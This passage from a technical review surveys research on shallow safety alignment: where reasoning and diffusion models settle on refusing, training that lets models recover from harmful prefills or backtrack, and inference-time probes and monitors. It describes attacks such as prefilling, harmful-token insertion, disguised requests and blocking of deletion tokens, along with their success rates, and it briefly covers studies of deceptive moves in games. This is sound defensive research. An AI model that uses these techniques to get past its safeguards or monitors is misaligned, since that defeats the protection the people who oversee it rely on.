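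Merrill and Srivastava also tried to predict the jumps from the text and from the model's internal activity, testing each predictor on a situation it had not seen in training. Predictors based on the text did little better than chance, with an AUC of at most 0.544. Predictors based on attention reached AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73. The most useful measurements were how far attention favoured the current sentence over earlier text, and how this balance changed between sentences.

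Some attention heads also influenced the outcome. The researchers replaced the activity of 0.8% to 8.3% of each model's heads during the deceptive sentence with activity from an honest alternative. In the card game, this made the deceptive sentence 45 to 75% less likely. Replacing the activity of the same heads also reduced deception in the other four situations, and replacing that of random heads had a much smaller effect.

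The method can also be applied to harmful responses, but the late turning points found for deception in the maze task may not appear there. Developers train models specifically to refuse harmful requests, and that training mostly affects the opening of a response. A model guiding someone through a maze has no standard refusal to open with. Some of the maze labels are also imprecise, since any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, even an honest mistake.

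### Whether the decision moves into the reasoning

A model that replies directly has to start refusing or complying with its first words, but a reasoning model could delay that decision for hundreds of tokens. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tests whether reasoning models do delay it, using 1,946 harmful and borderline requests. Four open models each wrote five reasoning traces per request and five answers per trace. A judge scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

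If the request alone settled the outcome, answers from different traces would vary no more than answers from the same trace. If instead one trace always leads to a refusal and another always leads to compliance, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 overall and 0 within each trace. All four models had a group of requests close to this second pattern, where the reasoning determined the answer. Fixing the trace greatly reduced the variation on average, and in gpt-oss-20b the average standard deviation within a trace was only 0.003.

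Other requests led to a refusal whichever trace the model wrote, particularly in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Low variation between continuations therefore shows that the outcome is settled, but that outcome may be safe or harmful. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever variation became low would also interrupt refusals.

To find where in the reasoning the outcome was decided, the researchers then took, for each model, 32 requests whose outcomes depended heavily on the trace and resampled ten times after each sentence. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned to reason by imitating a larger model, most of the variation in outcomes disappeared early, often after the first sentence. In gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety rules, the variation declined more gradually.

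Very similar first sentences could have opposite effects. For one request, an opening in which the model itself was "trying to figure out" the matter led to an average score of 0.98 over 15 continuations, while an opening in which someone was asking about it led to 0.00. A second model trained to imitate the same teacher scored 1.00 and 0.13 after these two openings. There were exceptions, and another "figure out" opening scored only 0.18.

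Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied a broader set of requests and found even less change during reasoning. They cut eight traces per request at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their length and sampled eight final answers from each. For a refusal rate q, they calculated

variation = 4 × q × (1 − q)

This measure is 0 when all the answers agree. With eight answers, it averages 0.875 if each outcome is equally likely. After 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2 in all four models, and it fell further as the reasoning went on.

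An average of 0.2 could mean that each partial trace leads to one outcome about 94% of the time, or that nearly a quarter of the traces are equally likely to go either way and the rest have a fixed outcome. The measure equals the uncertainty in H(t) only if the model resumes its reasoning after the cut. If the model has to answer immediately, the measure misses any change in outcome that further reasoning would have caused.

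Ri and colleagues also checked passages where the reasoning seemed to switch between favouring refusal and favouring compliance. These swings occurred in 15 to 34% of traces. The researchers sampled 100 answers before each swing and 100 after it, and 71 to 92% of swings had no statistically significant effect. About three-quarters came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. Some of the others may have had small effects, because samples of this size can miss a shift of less than about 14 percentage points when the outcome is still open. Among the swings with a significant effect, 87 to 98% moved the answer in the direction the text suggested.

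Switching reasoning on or off left the majority outcome unchanged for 70 to 97% of requests. Where it did change, three of the four models became more compliant with both harmful and harmless requests, and gpt-oss-20b became more likely to refuse both, so no model improved on both kinds of request.

These results are consistent once we account for how the researchers chose their cases. Across a broad set of requests, most outcomes are nearly settled before the reasoning starts or soon afterwards. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* focuses on the minority that are still undecided, and Merrill and Srivastava deliberately excluded settled cases. Within that minority, the turning point can come in the first sentence or well past the middle, depending on the model and the task. Early settlement does not imply safety, since Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful requests that Ri and colleagues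 used, so most of its early commitment must have been to comply.

### Whether a refusal survives to the answer

A model can reason about why a request is harmful and then answer it anyway. Yin and colleagues found that probe readings in some models favour refusal during the reasoning but drop at its last few tokens. When they cut the reasoning short and made the model answer straight away, the drop became smaller and refusals became more common, so the later reasoning in these models seems to have made refusal less likely.

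Resampling results suggest that the outcome may be settled some time before this drop, which may show when the coming answer becomes readable. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found that answers sampled from the same completed trace mostly agreed, and two of the models it tested belong to the same DeepSeek family as some of the models with this drop. If a trace nearly always leads to compliance, H(t) is already high before the closing tokens, whatever a refusal probe measures there.

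*RAPO* (2026) suggests that longer reasoning might hurt because the model treats the reasoning as context for its answer, and each judgement that something is harmful counts as one piece of evidence. One such judgement may be enough for a simple request, but a long trace about a complicated request can outweigh it. This would explain why cutting the reasoning short increased refusals. If it is right, repeating the judgement later in the reasoning should also help.

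Researchers study recovery within the reasoning by inserting bad reasoning and seeing whether the model corrects it. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) describes a test that starts the model on fluent but flawed reasoning for 313 harmful requests and judges only the final answer. That choice matters because a model that corrects itself before answering can still keep everything harmful out of its reply, whereas in a direct reply, any harmful text written before the correction is already part of the answer.

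Models seem to be poor at this kind of correction. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), models could accurately identify unhelpful thoughts when asked, but struggled to recover when researchers inserted the same thoughts into the models' reasoning. Larger models were often worse at recovering, and in a test with harmful thoughts, the smallest model in each of three families resisted them best. Most of the experiments used ordinary reasoning tasks, but they support the prediction that detecting a problem is separate from producing text.

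Models recover much more often with outside help. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used a second model to score the safety of reasoning by models that accept both images and text. When the score fell below a threshold, the system inserted a short reminder to think safely. In one model, this lowered the attack success rate from 63.3% to 5.7%. Intervening within the first one to three reasoning steps was usually enough. This is consistent with the outcome being decided early, but it does not show that the same reminder would fail later.

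An inserted reminder might make the model refuse more harmless requests as well as harmful ones. When Ri and colleagues tested a similar method on Olmo-3-7B-Think, compliance with harmful requests fell from 70.6% to 30.7%, but refusals of harmless ones rose from 21.2% to 49.1%. Ghosal and colleagues report that accuracy on a maths test hardly changed, but maths questions are unlikely to trigger unnecessary refusals.

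### Early in the text and early in the computation

In all the models discussed so far, the first words of the response are also the first the model generates, so we can't tell whether they matter because of where they appear in the text or because of when they are generated. Diffusion language models let us test these explanations separately because they can generate words out of order.

A diffusion model begins with a response made entirely of blanks, called masks, and fills them in over several steps, a process called denoising. At each step, it predicts a token for every masked position, using the request and any tokens already in place. The software keeps some of these predictions, often those the model is most confident in, and leaves the other positions masked for the next step. A token near the end of the response can therefore be filled in before the first word, and the model can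 then choose the first word to fit it.

In *Beyond Token Positions* (September 2026), Wang, Shi and colleagues studied two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. Before denoising began, they placed a refusing or compliant phrase at one of five points in a 128-token response, so the phrase always came first in the computation, wherever it appeared in the text. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses.

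| Model and phrase | No phrase | At 1% of the text | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, safety-trained, compliant phrase | 1.3 | 93.9 | 71.9 | 51.1 | 38.3 | 29.7 |
| Dream, safety-trained, compliant phrase | 1.9 | 74.1 | 31.6 | 20.5 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| LLaDA, base, refusing phrase | 86.3 | 7.7 | 16.6 | 35.1 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| Dream, base, refusing phrase | 66.5 | 10.9 | 24.6 | 35.8 | 48.6 | 60.4 |

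A compliant phrase had much less effect when it was placed later in the text, even at the same moment in generation. Placed three-quarters of the way through the response, it still raised LLaDA's rate of harmful responses from 1.3% to 29.7%, but it raised Dream's by only about three percentage points. A late phrase leaves less room for harmful text after it, which may partly explain the weaker effect.

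In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the timing of the intervention. At a chosen step, they checked the model's predictions and, if "sorry" or "can't" was the top choice at any masked position, filled it in immediately. In the base models, doing this in the first few steps reduced harmful responses, but doing it later than step 8 let the rate return towards its usual level. In the safety-trained models, the benefit had disappeared by about steps 16 to 32.

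Wang and colleagues conclude that early steps have the most influence. *DiffuGuard* (2025) reached the same conclusion by intervening at different stages of denoising. But in Wang and colleagues' experiment, fewer positions are still masked at late steps, and if "sorry" is no longer the top choice at any of them, which may happen, the method does nothing. Some of the decline at later steps may therefore occur because the method intervenes less often, rather than because each intervention has less effect.

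Wang and colleagues also tracked words associated with refusal in the first 16 positions of the safety-trained models' responses. "Appeared" in the table means that such a word was the model's top choice at some point, even if the software never placed it in the response.

| Final answer | Refusal word appeared (%) | Refusal word put in place (%) | Average steps it stayed active |
|---|---|---|---|
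| LLaDA, unsafe | 98 | 4.1 | 7.4 |
| LLaDA, safe | 100 | 98 | 21.3 |
| Dream, unsafe | 96 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| Dream, safe | 100 | 100 | 18.8 |

This evidence suggests that nearly every unsafe answer came close to a refusal at some point, but the list of refusal words weakens that reading. The list for Dream includes "really", "information" and "important", which also appear in ordinary answers. Wang and colleagues removed words that were common in harmless responses, but those responses were to programming tasks, where such words are rare.

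Wang and colleagues provide better evidence that these brief signals matter by intervening on them. When a refusal word stayed strong for three consecutive early steps and outweighed the signs of compliance, they put it in the response immediately. On one set of attacks, this lowered the share of harmful responses from 26.5% to 12.8% for Dream and from 40.5% to 34.0% for LLaDA. Accuracy on maths and news classification changed by half a percentage point or less.

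Diffusion models also make it possible to erase part of a response. Ordinary denoising keeps each token once it is placed, but the model recomputes the token's hidden state at every step as the surrounding text changes. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tracked tokens in LLaDA whose hidden states looked harmful when they were first placed. In successful attacks, 80% still looked harmful after 32 more steps and 72% after 96, so later context usually did not repair them. The method therefore masks these positions again and lets the model refill them. To do the same with a model that writes from left to right, the software would have to delete everything from that position onwards.

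## Training a model to recover from a bad start

Most models continue a harmful response once it contains a few dozen harmful tokens, probably in part because their training data contain almost no examples of responses that start out harmful and then change course. Several groups have therefore added such examples. In the simplest version, the model learns to refuse after harmful text. In others, it learns to mark text for software to delete.

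### Refusals that follow a harmful opening

Qi and colleagues built what they call safety recovery examples from 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer h and a refusal r. To make an example, they cut the harmful answer off after k tokens and attached the refusal directly, often in the middle of a sentence.

They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to minimise

loss = 0.2 × average of −log P(r | x, first k tokens of h) + 0.8 × average of −log P(y′ | x′)

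Here x is a harmful request, x′ is an ordinary request and y′ is the original model's answer to x′. The first term counts only the tokens of the refusal, so the model reads the harmful opening without learning to write it. The second term keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests as they were.

Half the time k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise k is a random number from 1 to 100, so each of those depths gets about 0.5% of the safety examples, and greater depths get none.

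The training cut the rate of harmful responses from 42.1% to 2.8% after five-token prefills and from 57.0% to 4.5% after 40-token prefills. After training, the rate rose very little as the prefill lengthened from five to 40 tokens.

The trained model also did better on harmful openings that it wrote itself. The attack that only changes the sampling settings succeeded on 11.3% of the usual requests, down from 54.9%. Some of this gain could come from the ordinary refusals in the training mix, but those refusals can't explain the results on prefills. When Lyu and colleagues gave the same model extra training on ordinary refusals alone, 50-token prefills still worked about 80% of the time.

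### Beyond the trained depth

A model trained this way can still turn back from harmful text after the first hundred tokens, but less reliably. Zhang and colleagues tested a copy of Gemma-2-9b-it with recovery training on long prefills. It refused about 90% of the time after 100 harmful tokens and between 47% and 61% of the time after 500, depending on the test set. The original model almost never refused after 500.

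If this copy was trained with Qi and colleagues' cut points, it still refused about half the time at five times the greatest depth used in its training. It must have learned something more general than a set of positions, but the protection clearly weakens with depth. Developers could train on longer openings, but Zhang and colleagues expect this to lead to an arms race between deeper training and deeper attacks.

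The ability to recover is also easy to lose. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the recovery-trained Gemma on ordinary, harmless instructions. After only 50 steps, its refusal rate at a depth of 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%.

Recovery training also didn't help Gemma resist one attack that disguises the request. The attack succeeded 94% of the time on the trained model and 92% on the original. A model may need to recognise that its response is harmful before it can recover, and a disguised request might prevent that, though this test can't confirm the explanation.

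### Harm inserted at any point

Recovery examples always begin with harmful text, so they don't cover responses that start as a refusal and turn harmful later. Lyu and colleagues showed that these responses are just as hard for a model to recover from. Then, in June 2026, they proposed a training method for this case based on adversarial training, which trains a model on the examples it currently handles worst.

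Each round has an inner step and an outer step. The inner step picks 32 random positions in a refusal. At each one it cuts the refusal off and appends the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer. It then scores all 32 partial responses:

margin = average log-probability of the next harmful tokens − average log-probability of the likeliest of four short refusals

Both averages are per token. In an invented example, the harmful continuation averages −0.6 after one insertion and the best refusal averages −2.1, so the margin is 1.5. After another insertion, the averages are −1.0 and −1.3, so the margin is 0.3. The inner step selects the first insertion because the harmful continuation has a larger margin over the refusal there.

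In the outer step, the model learns to write the complete original refusal after the selected partial response. The insertion that the model handles worst changes as the model learns.

For comparison, Lyu and colleagues trained another copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse after 50 harmful tokens at the start of a response. The table gives the attack success rate (%) for both copies.

| Harmful tokens | Inserted in a refusal: prefill-trained | Inserted in a refusal: insertion-trained | At the start: prefill-trained | At the start: insertion-trained |
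|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 18.4 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| 50 | 22.3 | 3.4 | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| 75 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 13.2 | 13.5 |
| 100 | 34.3 | 5.9 | 20.9 | 21.2 |

Insertion training helped a great deal with insertions but not at all with prefills. On 100-token prefills in two other models, it did better than prefill training for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (23.1% against 29.0%) but worse for Gemma-2-9b-it (29.2% against 22.6%).

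Lyu and colleagues see the method as a way to stop a model from continuing harmful text wherever it appears. The gap between 5.9% and 21.2% suggests that the model learned something narrower. During training, the start of the refusal is always still in the context when the model has to write that refusal again, so the model may have learned partly to copy it. A prefill contains no refusal to copy. Inserting the harmful text into a harmless answer instead of a refusal would test this explanation.

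The prefill-trained copy was also trained only on 50-token openings, so its 20.9% may overstate how often a 100-token prefill would succeed after training on Qi and colleagues' mixture of depths. The two copies differ both in where the harmful text appeared and in whether training searched for the worst case, so we can't tell how much the search contributed to the difference in their results.

### Starting again

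A refusal that comes after harmful text leaves that text in the response. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, added a reset token to the model's vocabulary so that the model could discard such text. If the model writes this token, the software returns only what follows it. The discarded text remains in the model's context, so it can still influence the new reply.

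The researchers started from base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They first used a safety classifier to find openings of unsafe answers that were long enough to be recognisably unsafe, and trained the models to follow these openings with the reset token and a safe reply. This had little effect. On 1,033 unsafe prompts, Gemma used the token in 2.4% of its responses and Llama in 0.2%.

They then applied DPO to pairs of responses. After an unsafe opening, the preferred response resets and gives a safe reply, while the rejected one continues. After a safe opening, the preferred response continues, while the rejected one resets and turns unsafe.

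The two responses in each pair share their opening, so those tokens cancel out when DPO compares the responses' probabilities. The training therefore acts only on what the model does next, whereas ordinary safety training with DPO can act largely on the first token. This may explain why the second stage worked much better than ordinary DPO on the same data. After the second stage, Gemma reset in 60.6% of its responses and Llama in 49.9%.

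| Responses judged unsafe (%) | Gemma, no reset | Gemma, reset | Llama, no reset | Llama, reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 10.8 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| Random sampling, one response | 25.2 | 7.6 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| After a prefilled opening | 50.4 | 11.6 | 85.0 | 2.6 |

The second row is the most informative about ordinary use, because the models wrote these responses from the first token, with normal random sampling. When the researchers drew ten responses to each prompt, at least one was unsafe for 66% of prompts with the ordinary Llama and 16% with the resetting one. If every prompt carried the resetting model's 2.8% risk per response, ten draws would have produced an unsafe response for about 25% of prompts rather than 16%, so the remaining risk is probably concentrated in a minority of requests.

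A reset doesn't guarantee a safe reply. Under an attack that hides the request in a long disguise, Llama reset in 84.5% of its responses, yet 37% of all responses were harmful. Only 15.5% contained no reset, so at least 21.5% of all responses were harmful despite one. The disguised request and the discarded text were both still in the context, and either could have led the model back to harmful content. This fits the prediction that discarded text still influences what follows, but it can't separate that influence from the effect of the disguised request.

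Resets also take time. On the unsafe prompts, users would have waited about a second longer for the first token of the final response, and the system delivered about 12% fewer useful tokens per second. Some of these resets were unnecessary because the opening was already safe. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of the delay with little loss of safety. The models almost never reset on prompts unrelated to safety.

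### Going back to a chosen point

If a long, useful answer contains one offensive sentence, starting again discards the useful text too. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to replace only the offending part. The model writes a token that signals a correction, repeats the harmful passage exactly, writes a second token and then writes a replacement. The software uses the repeated passage to identify what to remove. Each kind of violation has its own token, so an operator can make some corrections more or less likely than others.

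One test used 100 responses that began with a helpful answer and then turned toxic. Gemma 2 9B continued with something unsafe in 52% of cases after ordinary instruction training, 45% with resetting and 9% with BSAFE. With only 100 examples, the difference between 52% and 45% could easily be chance. Resetting may have failed here because the harm came late, or because these were ordinary questions with an offensive passage in the answer, whereas the original reset training used harmful requests.

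Refusing at the start and recovering later also appear to be partly separate abilities. Sel and colleagues fine-tuned a BSAFE model on 100 harmful examples while protecting only the first few tokens of its responses, as Qi and colleagues had done. The model still gave harmful responses to only 5.3% of plain requests, but prefills succeeded 80.3% of the time, up from 5.7% before the fine-tuning. When the researchers protected every position where the original model gave its correction tokens a combined probability above 1%, prefills succeeded 7.7% of the time.

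### Learning from the model's own mistakes

All of these methods teach recovery mainly from prepared text. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) added a stage in which the model is trained on its own responses. It also shortened the correction, so that the model writes only the type of violation and a single token meaning "go back X tokens", and the software then deletes that many tokens.

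The model first learns the format from 300,000 examples. The researchers made these by inserting a harmful passage into good answers and keeping the original text as the correct continuation. The model then writes its own full responses, and a second language model, the critic, scores them.

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe response without going back | +1.0 |
| Went back from harmful text and continued well | +1.0 |
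| Went back from harmful text and continued badly | −0.2 |
| Went back from text that was harmless | −0.5 |
| Left harmful text in place | −1.0 |

These rewards determine how likely harm must be before the model should go back. Suppose the latest passage is harmful with probability v, and that corrections turn out well 90% of the time. Leaving the text alone earns 1 − 2v on average. Going back earns −0.5 × (1 − v) + 0.88 × v, where 0.88 is the average reward for a justified correction. Going back is better when v is above about 0.44.

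The table also shows that the model gets the same reward for writing harmful text and successfully deleting it as for never writing it. The reward therefore discourages writing harmful text in the first place only because a correction might fail.

On harmful requests from a collection of real conversations, the trained models gave harmful responses 1 to 2% of the time, compared with 14 to 17% after the first stage alone and 24 to 28% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. When the researchers placed harmful text in the middle of a response, the first stage alone brought the rate down to 3 to 6%, and practice on the model's own responses made no clear difference.

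They also blocked the deletion tokens in one fully trained model. Its rate of harmful responses rose from 1% to 18%, compared with 24% for the ordinary model. Most of the improvement therefore came from correcting harmful text, and a smaller part from writing less of it. Blocking the tokens only in the middle of a response raised the rate to 7%, so in some of the model's own responses, a correction well after the beginning changed the outcome.

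The gains did not require a nearly perfect critic. The main critic was about 98% accurate on a small test set, and replacing it with one that was 82% accurate raised the harmful rate only to between 2% and 4%. But the method takes a lot of compute, about 800 GPU hours per model.

Deleting a few words and carrying on resembles most of the 959 repairs Levelt recorded, while a reset is closer to the 10 in which the speaker dropped the message.

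### Text the user has already seen

A deletion can't withdraw text that a user has already read. Chat services usually show a response as the model writes it, so they would have to hold back as many tokens as the model might later delete. Sel and colleagues suggest a small buffer for this. At 50 tokens per second, a buffer of 100 tokens would delay the text by two seconds. A buffer of that size would suit short corrections, but a reset can come at any point and discards everything before it.

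The published success rates count only the text that remains after deletion, which is appropriate only if nobody saw the deleted text. But anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can read the raw output and stop the model from producing deletion tokens. Zhang, Chi and colleagues explicitly assume that an attacker can't interfere with the reset token in this way. A refusal in ordinary words, as in Qi and colleagues' method, is harder to block, but it leaves the harmful text in place.

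### Making the early decision explicit

*ShallowDefend*, published in October 2026, takes the opposite approach. If the first tokens influence the rest so much, a developer can use them to improve the model's decision. At every turn, the model first writes one line about what the user really wants and whether it could cause harm, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply.

The method is meant to defend against attacks that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. The researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning on conversations labeled harmful or harmless. In one version, the model gets a reward of 1 if its last decision matches the label and it also writes a reply. If no reply were required, the model could get the full reward by deciding to refuse and then writing nothing. Another version uses a judge to score the reply and lets the model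 redirect the user to something safe.

The first version raised the average share of safe replies over five test sets from 59.9% to 90.4% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 46.1% to 93.4% in Qwen3-8B. Using the same format without training raised the shares to only 66.3% and 71.8%. Attacks written by people remained harder, and Llama replied safely to only 58.5% of them.

In the version with a judge, removing the decision line from the format did more damage than any other change the researchers tried. It left the model less safe than the original against human-written attacks. Removing the assessment did much less damage.

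The decision to comply or refuse only partly determines how safe the reply is. When the researchers forced trained models to decide to comply, the models still replied much more safely than untrained models. Training had therefore changed both how the models decide and how they reply.

The opposite test forced the model to decide to refuse, then prefilled its reply with harmful text. In untrained models, a few harmful tokens removed most of the protection. In the trained Llama, the protection faded gradually as the prefill got longer, while training Qwen made the protection last only slightly further into the prefill. So an early decision, even a careful one, can't replace recovery training if someone can write into the response. The researchers say the method isn't intended to defend against such attackers.

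### The effect on ordinary answers

Each group checked whether its training had made the model less useful, except that Lyu and colleagues measured only attacks in their main experiments. The checks differ too much to rank the methods. In the table, "without" means the original model or, for the reset token, a model trained on the same data without resets. The *ShallowDefend* figures are for the version that has no judge.

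| Method | Model | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Wins against an older model (%) | 51.8 | 49.5 |
| Reset token | Gemma-2-2B | Conversation, out of 10 | 5.20 | 4.96 |
| Reset token | Llama-3-8B | Conversation, out of 10 | 6.68 | 7.12 |
| BSAFE | Gemma 2 9B | School maths (%) | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Backtracking with reinforcement learning | Gemma 2 9B | General knowledge (%) | 70.6 | 70.7 |
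| *ShallowDefend* | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Conversation, out of 10 | 6.20 | 5.86 |
| *ShallowDefend* | Qwen3-8B | Conversation, out of 10 | 6.08 | 7.36 |

Most of these changes are small, but some of the tests could easily miss a problem. BSAFE left maths scores unchanged, but a year later Sel and colleagues found that, on real chat requests, a judge preferred the answers of a model trained on BSAFE's data to those of an ordinary model only 28.2% of the time. They blame the generic, lower-quality answers in that data. A model trained on their own data was preferred 49.4% of the time.

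False refusals need a separate test, because maths and general knowledge questions rarely provoke them. XSTest measures them with harmless requests that sound dangerous. Zhang and colleagues found that the original Gemma refused 14.0% of these requests and the recovery-trained Gemma refused 12.8%. But they report that recovery training increased false refusals in Llama-2.

The drawback was clearer for *ShallowDefend*, whose version without a judge raised false refusals on XSTest from 10.0% to 20.4% in Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% in Qwen. After training, both models refused more than half of a second set of harmless requests. The researchers also found almost no change on six tests of general ability, but they ran these tests without the chat format, so the models never wrote an assessment or a decision before answering.

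## Stopping or redirecting a response while it is being written

Recovery training changes a model's weights, and a little further training can undo it. Operators can also intervene while the model writes, without changing its weights. Their software can choose the first token, check the response at intervals, or monitor every token. Software can halt any response at any point, so a successful stop is little evidence of whether the model was already committed to a harmful response. Redirecting is a better test because the model has to continue the response in a different direction.

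### Choosing the first word

If the first few tokens strongly affect the outcome, an operator could influence it by choosing the first one. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) collect refusals from a model, check them with GPT-4 and count how often each first token occurs. For every new response, the software draws the first token in proportion to these counts, and the model writes the rest as usual. In six of the eight models they examined, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, the first token was always "I".

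Forcing a response to start with "I" mainly rules out openings such as "Sure", after which a harmful answer is much more likely. It doesn't guarantee a refusal, since the model can continue with "cannot" or with "'d be happy to". In Vicuna-7B, forcing "I" cut the success rate from 98% to 0% for an attack that appends an optimised string of tokens, and from 100% to 46% for an attack that disguises the request as a different task. A model that doesn't recognise a request as harmful can still answer it after any first word.

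These success rates come from checking responses against a list of refusal phrases, which can mislead. Without the defence, one attack on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a success rate of only 18%, yet GPT-4 rated the responses' harmfulness at 4.34 out of 5 on average. Forcing the first token lowered the success rate to 0% and the average harmfulness to 1.20, so the defence did help in this case.

The method adds about 2% to generation time, but its effect on harmless requests varies by model. Gemma-2-9B refused 20.8% of harmless XSTest requests, up from 12.0%, while Llama-2's rate rose only from 41.2% to 42.4%. Maths scores hardly changed, but Qwen's success on coding problems fell from 72.0% to 63.4%, perhaps because code doesn't naturally begin with "I".

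### Restarting the model's turn partway through

An operator can also return the model to the position where it usually refuses. Zhang and colleagues, who built the probes on inserted headers, based two defences on the same idea and called them Any-Depth Alignment.

The first form needs no training. The software pauses the response at intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and copies it. It adds the assistant header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the user receives the refusal and the response ends. Otherwise, the software discards the copy and the original response continues.

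The second form also inserts the header, but reads the header's hidden state with a linear probe instead of letting the model write. If the probe detects harm, the software halts the response. The researchers reused the probes from their earlier experiment and tested them on other data.

The table compares both forms with other defences for Gemma-2-9b-it. It gives the lowest and highest refusal rates across four sets of harmful requests, after 500 tokens of harmful prefill. In the self-reflection method, the software asks the model whether its previous response was harmful. Llama Guard and Granite Guardian are separate classifiers that read the text.

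| Defence | Refused or stopped at 500 tokens (%) | False alarms, XSTest (%) | False alarms, general knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3 | 14.0 | 0.2 |
| Recovery training | 47.0–61.3 | 12.8 | 0.3 |
| Self-reflection | 95.0–99.2 | 20.6 | 3.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 91.0–94.9 | 1.3 | 13.2 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 95.6–99.6 | 8.6 | 3.1 |
| Header and short lookahead | 79.2–93.6 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
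| Header and probe | 99.7–100 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The false alarms are not fully comparable, because those in the first two rows are refusals the model wrote itself, while those in the other rows are warnings from the added check. Gemma would still refuse about 14% of the XSTest requests on its own, so adding the probe would not reduce the refusals a user sees to 0.4%.

The probe is clearly the better detector, but the lookahead is more informative about whether the model is committed to a harmful response, because the model itself writes the refusal. The lookahead depends on the model's earlier safety training, so it worked less well in DeepSeek. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate after 500 tokens to over 95%. Without it, the model refused less than 25% of the time after only 100 tokens.

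The probe also remained more effective after further training than recovery training did. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, it still stopped more than 99% of responses with 100 tokens of harmful prefill. Each check took about 25 milliseconds regardless of the response's length, because the software reused computation the model had already done. A separate classifier took nearly 500 milliseconds to check a 10,000-token response.

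Attacks that alter the request were also less successful. With checks every 25 tokens, the probe cut their average success rate on Gemma from over 50% to 2%. But Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if any check caught it, however late in the response.

### Monitoring the text token by token

A separate classifier can check a response while it is being written, but one trained only on finished responses performs poorly on partial ones. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B as such a classifier. It correctly passed 93.3% of harmless responses when it checked them whole, but only 63.2% when it checked them repeatedly as text was added. It had not been trained on unfinished text, and the repeated checks also created many chances for a false alarm.

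To train a monitor for partial text, Li and colleagues needed labels for individual words. They had a language model find the harmful sentences in 29,000 responses, then labeled every noun, verb and other content word in those sentences as harmful. The monitor learns to predict these labels from the request and the text so far. It also learns to judge the whole response at its last token, and a third loss keeps the two judgements consistent:

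consistency loss = −log( 1 − r + r × m )

where r is the predicted probability that the whole response is harmful and m is the highest score of any token in it. With invented figures, r = 0.9 and m = 0.2 give a loss of 1.27, because the monitor condemns the response without finding a harmful word. Raising m to 0.95 cuts the loss to 0.05. When the researchers left this term out, the largest monitor caught 92.4% of harmful responses instead of 97.2%.

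With the term included, that monitor wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless responses. It stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average, and stopped about half of them within the first 10%. An operator can choose how many harmful tokens the monitor must find before it stops a response. Raising this number from 1 to 10 increased the share of stopped responses that were harmful from about 84% to 98%, but lowered the share of harmful responses caught from about 99% to 91%.

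These early detections may depend heavily on the request. Almost 99% of the harmful responses in the data were to harmful requests, compared with 37% of the harmless responses. A harmful request with no sign of a refusal is therefore strong evidence of a harmful response, whatever else the response contains so far. The monitor could be less accurate on harmless requests that lead to harmful responses, of which the data contained only 160 examples.

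### Forecasting the finished response

A partial response can be very likely to become harmful before it contains anything harmful. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) therefore train a text monitor to predict how harmful the finished response will be. For each partial response in the training data, they sample 16 continuations, four from each of four models, and another classifier scores every finished text for harm. The monitor learns to predict the average score.

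This average is close to an estimate of H(t), but the continuations come from a fixed group of models rather than the model the monitor will be used on. The forecast may therefore be wrong for a model that recovers unusually often or rarely.

Kavumba and colleagues tested the monitor on 813 unsafe responses already marked with the sentence where harm begins. A warning counted only if the monitor predicted harm at two tokens in a row, and it was on time if it came by the end of the marked sentence. They also tried training on the highest or lowest of the 16 scores. The last row of the table shows an existing monitor that learns to find the point where the text has already become unsafe.

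| Training target | On time (%) | Late (%) | Missed (%) | False alarms on safe responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 95.1 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| Average score | 92.6 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Lowest score | 82.5 | 9.0 | 8.6 | 4.1 |
| Point where text becomes unsafe | 89.9 | 2.2 | 7.9 | 4.6 |

Training on the highest score makes the monitor treat a partial response as dangerous if even one continuation was dangerous, so it warns sooner but raises more false alarms. A monitor trained on the average score does slightly better than the existing monitor on both kinds of error. The marked sentence was the first one in 91% of the responses, so this mostly tests whether the monitor catches harm near the start. A warning could also count as on time even if the user had already read nearly all of that sentence.

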